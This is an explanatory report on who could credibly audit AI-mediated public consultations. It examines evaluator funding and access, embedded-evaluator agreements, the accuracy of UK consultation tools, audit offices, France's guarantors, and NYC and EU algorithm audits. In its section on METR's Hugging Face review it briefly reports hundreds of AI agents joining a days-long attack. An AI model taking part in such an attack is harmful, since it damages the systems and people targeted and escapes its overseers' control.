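METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It reported $13.6 million in contributions for all of 2024, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because commitments may cover several years. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face review. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. This is apparently a change, because METR's founder, Barnes, once wrote that it was open to such donations within limits, including a cap of half its funding.

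AVERI accepts donations from employees of leading AI companies. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that they contributed some of the $7.5 million it had raised toward its $13 million goal. Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI after leaving OpenAI, welcomes these donors as people who "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. He may well be right about their motives, but a participant who disliked the result of a company's consultation would have reason to doubt an auditor whose donors worked for that company.

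Other dependencies are less direct. Redwood Research, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face incident with METR, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of that funding depends on two AI companies' stock-market listings. A damaging audit could therefore, in principle, reduce the evaluator's future funding without anyone intending it.

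Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* covers a similar allegation, that Anthropic shares held by Dustin Moskovitz's foundation indirectly support METR. Protos did not check the claim. METR's published list of funders includes neither of the two philanthropic bodies named in the allegation, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds.

Such a long chain probably gives METR's staff little reason to soften a verdict, though it may look bad. METR could have a more direct conflict if it audited a British government consultation, because the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, is among its funders.

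### How access can bind an unpaid auditor

METR has been unusually frank about its other ties. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes its disclosure that working with unreleased models and receiving free computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR also disclosed that it shared a research centre with some AI company staff and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with such staff.

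The fear of losing access can bias an evaluator as payment would, because an evaluator without access has less to publish, which gives donors less reason to support it. A company can also weaken an audit by limiting the evaluator's time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and got four. At least 20 are often necessary, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators.

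Confidentiality rules can limit what an evaluator reports. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, a model that outsiders can download. Its report originally mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft, but OpenAI treats drafts as confidential and asked METR to remove the reference. METR did so, disclosed the edit and left its conclusions unchanged, so the deletion did little harm. Keeping drafts confidential could do more harm in a consultation, where it could hide the best evidence that a sponsor had picked the most convenient of several summaries.

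METR's Hugging Face report is evidence that an evaluator can embarrass a company that gives it access. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, the report describes hundreds of agents joining an attack that lasted several days. However, OpenAI had already disclosed the break-in, so METR could not have protected the company much by keeping quiet. The case is weaker evidence that an evaluator would expose a ministry for dropping an objection from a consultation summary, because the ministry will rarely have disclosed the omission first.

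The review also had practical limits. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers spent a total of six days on site and left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered much worse than that of human researchers. An auditor with 64,600 responses to read would be tempted to rely on AI agents too. It should have people read a random sample, or it may repeat the mistakes of the model it is checking.

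### Who controls the report?

The terms on which evaluators work became a public dispute in autumn 2026. On the weekend of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same.

Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out what its signatories thought would make this credible. They wanted evaluators to have "full editorial control", the same access as a senior employee doing similar work, and private conversations with staff. Companies could remove sensitive material before publication, but only for listed reasons and within a time limit. Evaluators would also need protection from lawsuits and from losing their funding after an unflattering report. More than 200 researchers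 and evaluators eventually signed, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Several signatories run evaluation organisations and would gain from more demand for their services, but the conditions still seem sensible.

Both companies initially sought significant power over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. This is a real difficulty in evaluating models, because the information that reveals a risk may also be commercially valuable. It is a weaker excuse for restricting what auditors publish about a consultation, because the prompt for sorting the public's replies is unlikely to be worth much to a competitor.

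In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face review. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was being fired because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

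OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns or speaking out. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said that the three researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the breach went beyond what they had described in an open letter. It did not publish the details, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

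Even if OpenAI's account is correct, employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong may avoid talking to evaluators. The September letter asked for evaluators to be protected from retaliation, but not the staff they interview. In a consultation, the same protection would not cover an official who knows why a theme disappeared between the third and fourth drafts.

### What the companies had agreed by December

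Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the announcement at length.

| Agreement | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six METR staff have offices, company hardware and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic has no veto, but can require narrow redactions that METR may publicly question |
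| Anthropic and SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and staff | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI and METR | OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning training run | The scope is narrower than METR proposed, and a second assessment depends on further agreement |
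| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks with selected models, safety tests and staff | Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Analysis of models' inner workings during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

METR got much broader access from Anthropic than from OpenAI, so its terms depended heavily on what each company would give. Transluce's chief executive had signed the September letter, yet Transluce accepted much less than the letter asked for. Transluce may reasonably have decided that a limited assessment was better than none. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also signed the letter, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

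Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that under OpenAI's terms, none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages and they needed approval to talk to many employees. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements.

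Apollo also can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. Under the same rule, an auditor couldn't publish an official's claim that a minister's office had removed an objection without the ministry's confirmation or other proof. The logs and drafts could provide that proof if the auditor had a right to see them.

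### The Collective Intelligence Project's problem

The Collective Intelligence Project would not be a suitable auditor of Anthropic's 2023 exercise, even with perfect access, because it helped to run the exercise. It would be judging choices it had helped make, such as which statements to remove and where to set the cut-off. Its executive director signed the September letter in a personal capacity. The letter's specific minimum rules cover ownership, other business and payment for favourable findings, but they don't mention self-review.

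The organisation would be more useful as a witness, explaining decisions and handing over records to someone else. It could also audit a consultation it had no part in. It would know where to look for mistakes, though it might be reluctant to conclude that a method it uses doesn't work.

### Can a campaign group check a consultation on its own cause?

An advocacy group that wants strict AI laws has a reason to find that the public wants them too, so a reasonable opponent won't believe its audit. This objection would apply to the organisers of the People's Consultation on AI even if they read every Canadian response honestly. Moore and colleagues' work on affiliation suggests that such a group could slant its reading without knowing it.

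Supporters of advocacy groups can reply that nobody is neutral about AI policy, and that open opponents are easier to allow for than experts with hidden sympathies. Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that company-run exercises aimed at consensus can hide whom they exclude, and that organised groups need the means to challenge decisions from outside. Their argument supports having several critics, but it doesn't show that any one of them should decide an audit's outcome. They also note that public interest groups often lack money and technical expertise.

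The coin-jar experiments are a reason not to rely on disclosure alone, since advisors exaggerated more after disclosing their conflicts of interest. But the people they advised saw the jars only briefly. An opposing group with the same consultation replies can examine them as closely as it likes and point out where the first group exaggerates.

Groups that audit without the sponsor's cooperation may also face legal threats. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that researches algorithms and campaigns about them, had about 1,500 volunteers install a browser add-on that recorded what Instagram showed them. In 2021 Facebook, Instagram's owner, told the group that the project broke its terms of service. By AlgorithmWatch's account, Facebook also hinted at formal action, and the group ended the project that July because it could not risk a lawsuit against such a rich company. Facebook denied threatening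 to sue and said it was concerned about users' privacy.

AlgorithmWatch stopped even though no court had decided who was right. A consultation's sponsor can reduce this risk by giving auditors written permission to use the replies and agreeing on privacy rules in advance.

### Two opponents and one protocol

A sponsor could appoint two groups with opposing interests, perhaps a technology trade association and a digital-rights group. Before seeing the official summary, the groups would agree on a random sample of replies, a definition for each category and a test for a serious omission. They would then each read the sample separately, compare results and publish both sets of findings. Rival psychologists have run joint studies, known as adversarial collaborations, but nobody appears to have tried this on an AI-mediated consultation.

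In the earlier example, two auditors read 500 replies. One finds that 12% (60 replies) want AI companies to be legally liable, and the other finds 20% (100 replies). If all 60 are among the 100, the auditors disagree about only 40 replies, which they could publish without names for others to judge. If the official summary doesn't mention liability at all, both may call that a serious omission even if they still disagree about the 40.

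Pairing opposed groups should also catch more faults. Suppose each group would find and report 70% of the omissions that hurt its side but only 10% of those that help it. If the two work independently, there is a 73% chance that at least one reports an omission that hurts one side and helps the other. If both had to agree before reporting, the chance would fall to 7%, so each must be free to publish alone. To discourage false alarms, each should have to identify the replies behind an accusation and let the other check them.

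The pair would be much worse at noticing omissions that affect people neither group represents. If each group reports only 10% of these omissions, the chance that at least one group reports a given omission is 19%. Two English-speaking groups might agree to discard the French replies, as Mahajan did in Canada. A sponsor could also weaken the audit by choosing a weak opponent, so an outside body should appoint the pair and give both groups enough money to do the work.

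To audit extrapolation, the groups could agree in advance how to score predictions against held-out answers. This would not work for people who boycotted the consultation, because they gave no answers, and each group would be tempted to claim them as supporters.

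## Can government bodies audit consultations run by governments and AI companies?

Academics, evaluators and campaign groups need a sponsor's permission to see its prompts and discarded drafts. Some government bodies have the legal power to demand them, and don't depend on fees from the organisations they check. But the sponsor is often a government too, so it matters which part of government does the checking.

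A safety institute tests advanced AI models and usually belongs to a ministry. A national audit office examines what ministries do and reports to parliament. In Britain the difference is stark:

| | AI Security Institute | National Audit Office |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), with no statute of its own | National Audit Act 1983 and a further act of 2011 |
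| Head | Government appointee | Officer of the House of Commons, with a single ten-year term |
| Budget | Comes from DSIT | A commission of MPs reviews it and puts it to parliament |
| Access to data | Companies cooperate voluntarily | Legal right to the documents of the bodies it audits |
| Publication | Subject to the department it belongs to | Reports to parliament and decides what its reports say |

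The 1983 act bars the National Audit Office from questioning the merits of government policy. The office could still report that a ministry had misstated what the public wrote, because that concerns accuracy rather than policy.

### DSIT's own tool

The Incubator for AI, a team of engineers inside DSIT, built Consult, the British government's tool for analysing consultations. The AI Security Institute is also part of DSIT, so if it audited a consultation that used Consult, the department would be checking its own product. The institute's staff might audit it honestly, but they answer to the same minister as the engineers, so a participant whose side lost would have good reason to be suspicious.

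DSIT's *Consult*, a transparency record published in May 2025, describes how OpenAI's GPT-4o analyses consultation replies. The model first classifies each reply as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. It then lists the topics in batches of replies, merges similar ones, rewords them neutrally and assigns topics from the final list to each reply. Officials can edit the list of topics and correct the assignments.

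The neutral rewording deserves an auditor's attention because it can hide whether people supported or opposed a proposal. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, DSIT gives "freedom of choice" as an example of a topic, which doesn't show whether people wanted the adverts banned. Consult separately records whether people agreed, but officials could leave that out of their summary. In a Scottish trial, some reviewers labelled replies "Other" because they had no better way to record a negative view.

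### How accurate is Consult?

In the first test, two policy advisers and Consult each sorted a sample of old replies into themes, and a senior adviser decided which themes were right. The two advisers matched the senior adviser on 70–73% of themes, and Consult matched on 62%. DSIT's description of Consult as comparable to one of the two advisers is therefore generous. However, the two advisers agreed with each other only 62% of the time, so there often wasn't one right answer.

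Later tests mostly use an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the tool's chosen themes that were right) and recall (the share of the right themes that it found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a reviewer thinks a reply raises themes A and C, and Consult picks only A, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes Consult's first trial on a live consultation, which was about regulating cosmetic procedures in Scotland. Reviewers checked and corrected Consult's answers, leaving 60% unchanged, and the average F1 score was 0.76. Consult was poor at detecting gaps in its list of themes. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. The reviewers later felt that Consult's original, longer list had covered many of these replies, so they may have cut too many themes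 from it.

These differences can change which theme ranks first. On the question Makinson and colleagues chose as an illustration, Consult put theme A ahead by 318 replies to 277, while the reviewers put theme B ahead by 329 to 250, so a minister who asked for the public's main concern would have got a different answer from each. Makinson and colleagues argue that such differences hardly matter because the ranking of themes stayed nearly the same.

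In the largest test, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability benefits, according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). Agreement, measured by F1, was 0.816 between Consult and a reviewer but 0.710 between two reviewers. The Incubator concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process.

That conclusion is too strong, because the reviewers again started from Consult's answers. Two people correcting the same draft can easily differ more from each other than from the draft. In this test, a reviewer left Consult's answer unchanged 73% of the time. If two reviewers each did that independently, both would leave the same answer unchanged only 53% of the time, and when both changed it, their changes might differ. The Incubator's two figures also come from different phases, and experts gave more feedback on the themes between those phases.

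Consult scored lowest on replies from an organised campaign about the same reforms. When two people reviewed each reply, Consult scored about 0.46 against one reviewer and 0.42 against the other, slightly below the 0.48 between the two reviewers. In a second phase, with a single reviewer, it scored 0.86. The Incubator found this encouraging, but such a large jump needs to be explained before anyone relies on the higher score. People who reply through campaigns are also the participants most likely to suspect that a government isn't listening.

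The Incubator does publish its code and its unflattering results, which gives outsiders more material to examine than Canada's ministry offered. Nesta, a British charity, has also asked members of the public whether the government should use Consult. Still, the government plans to use Consult on major consultations without officials reading every reply, and its main evidence for doing so comes from the team that built the tool.

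### The Department for Transport's tool

The Department for Transport (DfT) has a separate Consultation Analysis Tool, which runs on Google's Gemini models. The tool puts the replies through the models several times, in a different order each time, and merges the resulting lists of themes. It also lists "golden insights", points that only a few people made but that might matter for policy.

Officials then read a random sample of replies and revise the list. DfT gives them a way to estimate how many they must read to be about 95% sure of catching every main theme. Finding rare objections takes far bigger samples. An official must read 59 random replies to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, an objection that 5% of people raised, and 299 if 1% raised it.

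Finally, several models decide which themes each reply contains, and a theme counts only if a majority agree. If three models are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, voting doesn't improve accuracy. Gemini models probably share some of their mistakes, so the benefit should be somewhere in between.

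The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) is more informative than the later Consult tests because it includes blind comparisons, in which people analysed the replies without seeing the tool's answers. The other comparisons come from live consultations, where people corrected the tool's work.

| | Blind | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people's themes that the tool found | 75% | 90% |
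| F1 for assigning themes to replies | 0.75 | 0.93 |

DfT acknowledges that reviewers may be inclined to accept an answer they have already been shown. This probably explains some of the gap, but the two sets of tests also used different replies, and DfT improved the tool as testing went on. The tool missed 41 of 165 themes in the blind tests, which is a good reason to keep people involved.

But some of the reviewers are officials working on the policy, and DfT lets them remove themes they consider unimportant "from a policy perspective". An official who favours a new road could honestly decide that objections to all road-building are irrelevant. An auditor should see every theme that reviewers deleted and their reasons for deleting it. DfT already asks reviewers to justify changes in a comment, so these records should exist.

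The Department for Transport (DfT) built the tool with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and the two evaluated it together, according to DfT's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool v1.0 evaluation*. Google says it also helped build the tool. The evaluation is a self-review, though a candid one. DfT reports that on the worst questions in the blind tests, F1 fell to 0.46 for finding themes and 0.62 for assigning them, and it admits that it can't rule out bias against some groups. It found no bias on the three questions it examined, but only seven respondents had no formal qualifications and only 11 were 70 or over.

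The evaluation also concludes that users don't need to formally check how the tool assigned themes. DfT expects the tool to save £1.5–4 million a year, so it had a reason to favour this conclusion, though an independent evaluator might have reached it too. Like the Canadian ministry's 90% success rate, these results from DfT and the Incubator don't cover the summary that officials eventually write.

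### A panel that can only advise

DSIT has some outside scrutiny. Its Government Digital Service, which runs the government's shared digital services, set up a Responsible AI Advisory Panel that first met in March 2026. Government Transformation's *DSIT launches responsible AI panel to guide ethical use in government* describes a panel of 8 to 12 external experts who advise officials and ministers. Ministers also attend the meetings, according to the Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*.

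The panel's chair, Jeni Tennison, writes in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026) that the panel is "not a governance body" and can't provide assurance that public bodies use AI responsibly. The panel is a pilot and plans to publish an independent report at the end of its first term.

The panel can still help before a consultation starts, for example by pressing DSIT to publish prompts or keep drafts. It spent much of a June 2026 meeting on the transparency of government AI tools, according to the Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel summary* (2026). But experts who advise on a consultation's design would find it harder to audit the result.

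### Safety institutes and company consultations

The AI Security Institute would be a better choice when a company sponsors the consultation, because DSIT wouldn't be checking its own work. Its staff test companies' models before release and are used to handling confidential material. Like the non-profit evaluators, they have the technical skills but would need help with survey methods.

But they depend on the company's goodwill for access and on ministers for their mandate. In February 2025 the British government changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security" and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A slanted summary of public opinion is a form of bias, so auditing one would not fit easily within that remit. On the same day, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services. DSIT also uses OpenAI's model in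 Consult, so it deals with both companies whose consultations it would most likely be asked to audit.

The US institute's role changed more sharply. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it industry's main government contact for testing under voluntary agreements. The department also told it to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. If a company's consultation found that the public wanted strict rules, the center would have to judge fairly a result that its own department might not welcome.

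Both changes show how easily a minister can redirect a body with no law protecting its remit, though they don't show that the institutes' technical work is biased. A participant might trust an institute under one government and distrust it under the next, even if its staff and methods stayed the same.

### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit has shown that an audit office can examine government algorithms. In 2021 it drew up basic requirements for them because the government had no such list. It consulted many government organisations, which gave them some influence, but the standard was settled before the audit began. The Court then chose nine algorithms at nine organisations by assessing their risks, as it explains in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022).

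The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that the other three met all the requirements. The problems included bias, the risk of data leaks, and weak control over an algorithm's performance. The minister responsible for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings and to report to parliament, whereas the critics in Canada got no comparable answer from their ministry.

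An audit office can also audit the same subject more than once. *Speech Ewout Irrgang, Vice-President Netherlands Court of Audit* (Irrgang, 2021) describes the Court's annual audit of every ministry. The Court's wider review of AI, *Focus on AI in central government* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2024), covered 70 government organisations, which reported 433 systems. The Court found that the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems and had entered only 5% in the public register.

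The Court also found that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. In *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), the Court contrasts a system that administers benefits with a less risky one that summarises internal documents. A consultation tool could easily be classified as low risk because it resembles the second system, although a minister may base a new law on its summaries of public replies. An audit office that chooses cases by their declared risk might never examine the tool.

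The Dutch audit checked whether organisations had their algorithms under control. An algorithm could pass and still produce a slanted summary, so the Court would need extra requirements, such as a comparison with a random sample of replies. Audit offices also tend to work slowly and choose their own subjects. Their powers mostly cover only government bodies, so they can't demand Anthropic's or OpenAI's records unless the law changes. They can audit the agencies that regulate private firms, as New York State's comptroller has done.

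Audit offices also differ in how independent they are. In Le Monde's *Lorsque les contre-pouvoirs dépendent, dans leur désignation, de l'autorité* (2026), a coalition including trade unions complained that the French executive has too much say in who leads the country's watchdogs, including its audit office.

### France's guarantors

France also has a public body dedicated to overseeing consultations, the National Commission for Public Debate (CNDP). It dates from 1995 and became an independent authority in 2002. The Code de l'environnement's *Article L121-1* (2021) makes it responsible for protecting the public's right to take part in planning major projects led by the state, local authorities or private companies.

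For each consultation, the Commission appoints "guarantors", who check that people receive proper information and can express their views (CNDP, 2023). Candidates first apply to join a national list, and the Commission decides whether to admit them or renew their place, as in its *Décision n° 2025 / 144 / LISTE GARANTS / 28* (2025). For a decarbonisation scheme along the Rhône valley, it named two guarantors in July 2024 and another that October (CNDP, *Décision n° 2024 / 153 / RHONE DECARBONATION / 2*, 2024).

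The developer therefore doesn't usually choose its own guarantor, but Bordeaux Métropole, a local authority, says that the organisation behind a project can sometimes do so. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, would have had the Commission appoint the guarantor whenever it recommends a consultation with one, on the grounds that this would give the guarantor the necessary independence.

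The Commission pays its own members and those of the special commissions that run large debates, according to a ministerial answer to the Assemblée nationale. It appears to pay the guarantors it appoints as well. This keeps the developer from setting the fee, but the payments can still be questioned. The minister was replying to an MP who had asked why payments to the Commission's members were due to triple in 2010.

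Guarantors can't stop a project, but they can influence it through a series of public steps described by Cerdd, a French centre for sustainable development. The guarantors publish a report, the developer has to reply, and the Commission gives its opinion on the quality of the reply. If the project goes ahead, the consultation continues under a guarantor. Cerdd claims in its presentation that 60% of projects changed after such consultations, though some would have changed anyway, and the figure doesn't show how much they changed. The required reply is still worth copying, because it keeps a sponsor from ignoring the guarantors' report.

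Critics have long questioned the Commission's independence and its effect on decisions, and Fourniau traces these disputes back to its early years. One concern is the choice of its head, whom France's president proposes and parliamentary committees question at hearings (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 38*, 2018). The president's nominee in 2023, Marc Papinutti, was a former state engineer who described his varied career in transport in *Questionnaire de Mme Lisa Belluco, rapporteure, à l'attention de M. Marc Papinutti* (Belluco and Papinutti, 2023). That career would help him understand the many transport projects that come before the Commission, but it could also raise doubts about his independence. A similar concern would arise if a former AI company executive appointed the auditors for AI consultations.

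In 2019, the government went ahead without the Commission when it held a "great national debate" after the yellow-vest protests. The Commission's president, Chantal Jouanno, had agreed to advise on the debate but withdrew before it began. An MP asked whether the government had pushed her out for political reasons. In its answer to the Assemblée nationale, the government maintained that the decision was hers and that five newly appointed guarantors would protect the debate's independence.

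A consultation on AI norms would fall mostly outside the Commission's remit, which centres on projects that affect the environment. A law could create a similar body for AI-mediated consultations and require ministries and companies to notify it before they begin one. Its guarantors would have a great advantage over an audit office, which usually starts work after the decision, because they could see the prompts, deleted themes and early drafts while the sponsor was still producing them. They would need technical help, and they would have to avoid advising on the prompts so that they didn't end up reviewing their own work.

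## What do commercial audits of algorithms show about audit firms?

France's guarantors would need technical help to follow what a language model did, and an audit office might need extra staff to finish before a minister decides. Either could hire a commercial audit firm. Large firms can assemble a team at short notice and have set procedures for drawing samples and keeping evidence. They also normally carry insurance that covers client lawsuits over careless work. Participants in a consultation have no contract with the firm, so they would probably get nothing from that insurance.

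Audit firms can also be quick. Google reports that the accounting firm EY finished audits of five Google services on 27 August 2025, less than three months after the end of the year they covered. That round of audits was published only in late November, according to Albert (2025) in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

No firm appears to have published an audit of an AI-mediated consultation. The evidence on how firms behave comes from two laws that created markets for auditing algorithms, one in New York City and one in the European Union.

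### Hiring tools in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to help decide whom to hire or promote. Before using such a tool, and every year after that, an employer must hire an independent auditor to test it for bias. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day.

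The test is simple. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. The auditor calculates such ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. Software can do most of this, and Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe one such program in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They work for Eticas, the audit firm that developed the program for employers, but they point out weaknesses in the law, including unreliable data and the choice of which groups to count.

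The ratio is only as reliable as the data behind it, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer who finds one auditor too demanding can therefore look for another, much as banks shopped for credit ratings.

Few employers published audits at first. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count by Groves and colleagues of only 19 in the law's first six months. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so an outsider can't tell whether one with no audit on its website is breaking the law, doesn't use such a tool, or has decided that its recruiters don't rely on the tool enough for the law to apply. The title of a 2024 study of the law by Wright and colleagues, *Null Compliance*, describes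 this problem well.

A rule requiring audits of AI-mediated consultations could have the same gap. A ministry could say that its officials wrote the summary and the model merely helped, which would be true of Canada's consultation and of most uses of Consult. The rule would need to cover any consultation in which a model sorted or summarised replies, however much work people did afterwards.

### What the state comptroller found

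The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of that enforcement. The department had looked at the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and what the companies had posted. Their firm sells such audits, so stricter enforcement would bring it business. The problems were also only potential violations, and one company could account for several. On the other hand, all 32 companies had published an audit, and the comparison does not cover employers who had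 not.

The department mostly waited for complaints, but few could reach it. The comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to report problems with hiring tools, and 75% of the calls went to the wrong place. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer. The department also had not asked the city's technology office for help judging possible violations.

The department agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look for violations unless someone complained, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence that many employers were breaking the law, though it is unlikely to find such evidence without looking.

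Publishing an audit therefore did not ensure that anybody competent read it. New York's job applicants had little reason or ability to read one closely. Organised groups on the losing side of a consultation probably would, but they would need the consultation replies as well as the auditor's summary to find what the auditor had missed.

### Europe's yearly audits of large platforms

Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an audit every year. The auditor must assess with "a reasonable level of assurance" whether the service met its duties under the act, according to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024). The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Any opinion other than "positive" must include recommendations and a timetable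 for carrying them out, according to the text of the act in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023).

The act sets stricter independence rules than most voluntary audits follow. It limits which other services an auditor may sell to the platform and how many years the auditor may serve, and it bars fees that depend on the audit's result. KPMG (2025) found that first-round reports generally included documents attesting that the auditor was independent and competent. But the platform still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the following year.

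Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the first 19 audits. Many of the auditors already had business relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments*. These relationships don't necessarily break the rules, which limit the other services auditors can provide to platforms but don't ban them all.

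KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives the latest full count of the auditors' verdicts, for the round published in 2025. KPMG sells these audits, so it has an interest in showing that they work.

| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Duties rated positive | 72% | 79% |
| Duties rated positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
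| Duties rated negative | 11% | 6% |

In the 2025 round, 19 of the 23 services failed overall, but this is weak evidence that the audit firms are strict, because failing a single duty usually seems to be enough to fail overall. A service with 50 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each would have a 95% chance of failing at least one. The public learns little from an overall verdict that almost every service fails, so the ratings for each duty matter more.

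Those ratings probably overstate the platforms' compliance. The three percentages add up to 100, so they leave out the duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. These made up 17% to 20% of duties at Zalando, Facebook and Instagram, the services where this was most common. If a platform fails 10 of its 50 duties and the auditor reaches no conclusion on eight of those 10, the recorded failure rate is 2 out of 42, or about 5%, when the true rate is 20%.

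### What happened to a critical auditor

Auditors declined to judge compliance with many of these duties because the European Commission, which enforces the act, was already investigating the platform. EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold an opinion in many such cases. The group says this is because the Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert thinks the firms also fear being sued if the Commission later contradicts them. The legal liability that should make auditors careful may therefore also have led them to withhold opinions.

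Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds nothing in Article 37 that allows an auditor to skip a duty for this reason. EY skipped 14 provisions in its first audit of Facebook, although it said Facebook had cooperated fully. These were among the provisions on which the public most needed a second opinion.

FTI Consulting, a smaller firm, judged even the duties under Commission investigation in the first audit of X. It gave X negative ratings for how it assessed and reduced risks to society, and no other auditor gave negative ratings on those duties. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, arguing that the Commission might eventually disagree with them. For the second round, X hired BDO, which belongs to the industry group and gave no conclusion where the Commission was investigating. By KPMG's count, every rating BDO did give was "positive" or "positive with comments".

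This looks like a platform replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one, and Albert asks whether the system has already succumbed to "audit capture". But X's motive is unproven, and some other European audit rules require companies to change auditors regularly. BDO also gave X a negative overall opinion because of the many investigations, while EY, in the same situation, gave Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion.

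Other cases suggest that auditors can sometimes keep a client after a harsh verdict. In 2026, FTI rated the pornography site Pornhub non-compliant on protecting children for the second year running. It rejected Pornhub's argument that checking every visitor's age would push people to less safe sites, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). There is no full count for that year because platforms had not published all of their reports by 1 December. Wikipedia kept its auditor, the small firm Holistic AI, and went from no negative ratings in the first round to the largest share of negative ratings of any service in the second. This change may be exaggerated, because Holistic AI rated whole articles of the Digital Services Act and KPMG applied each rating to every duty in the article.

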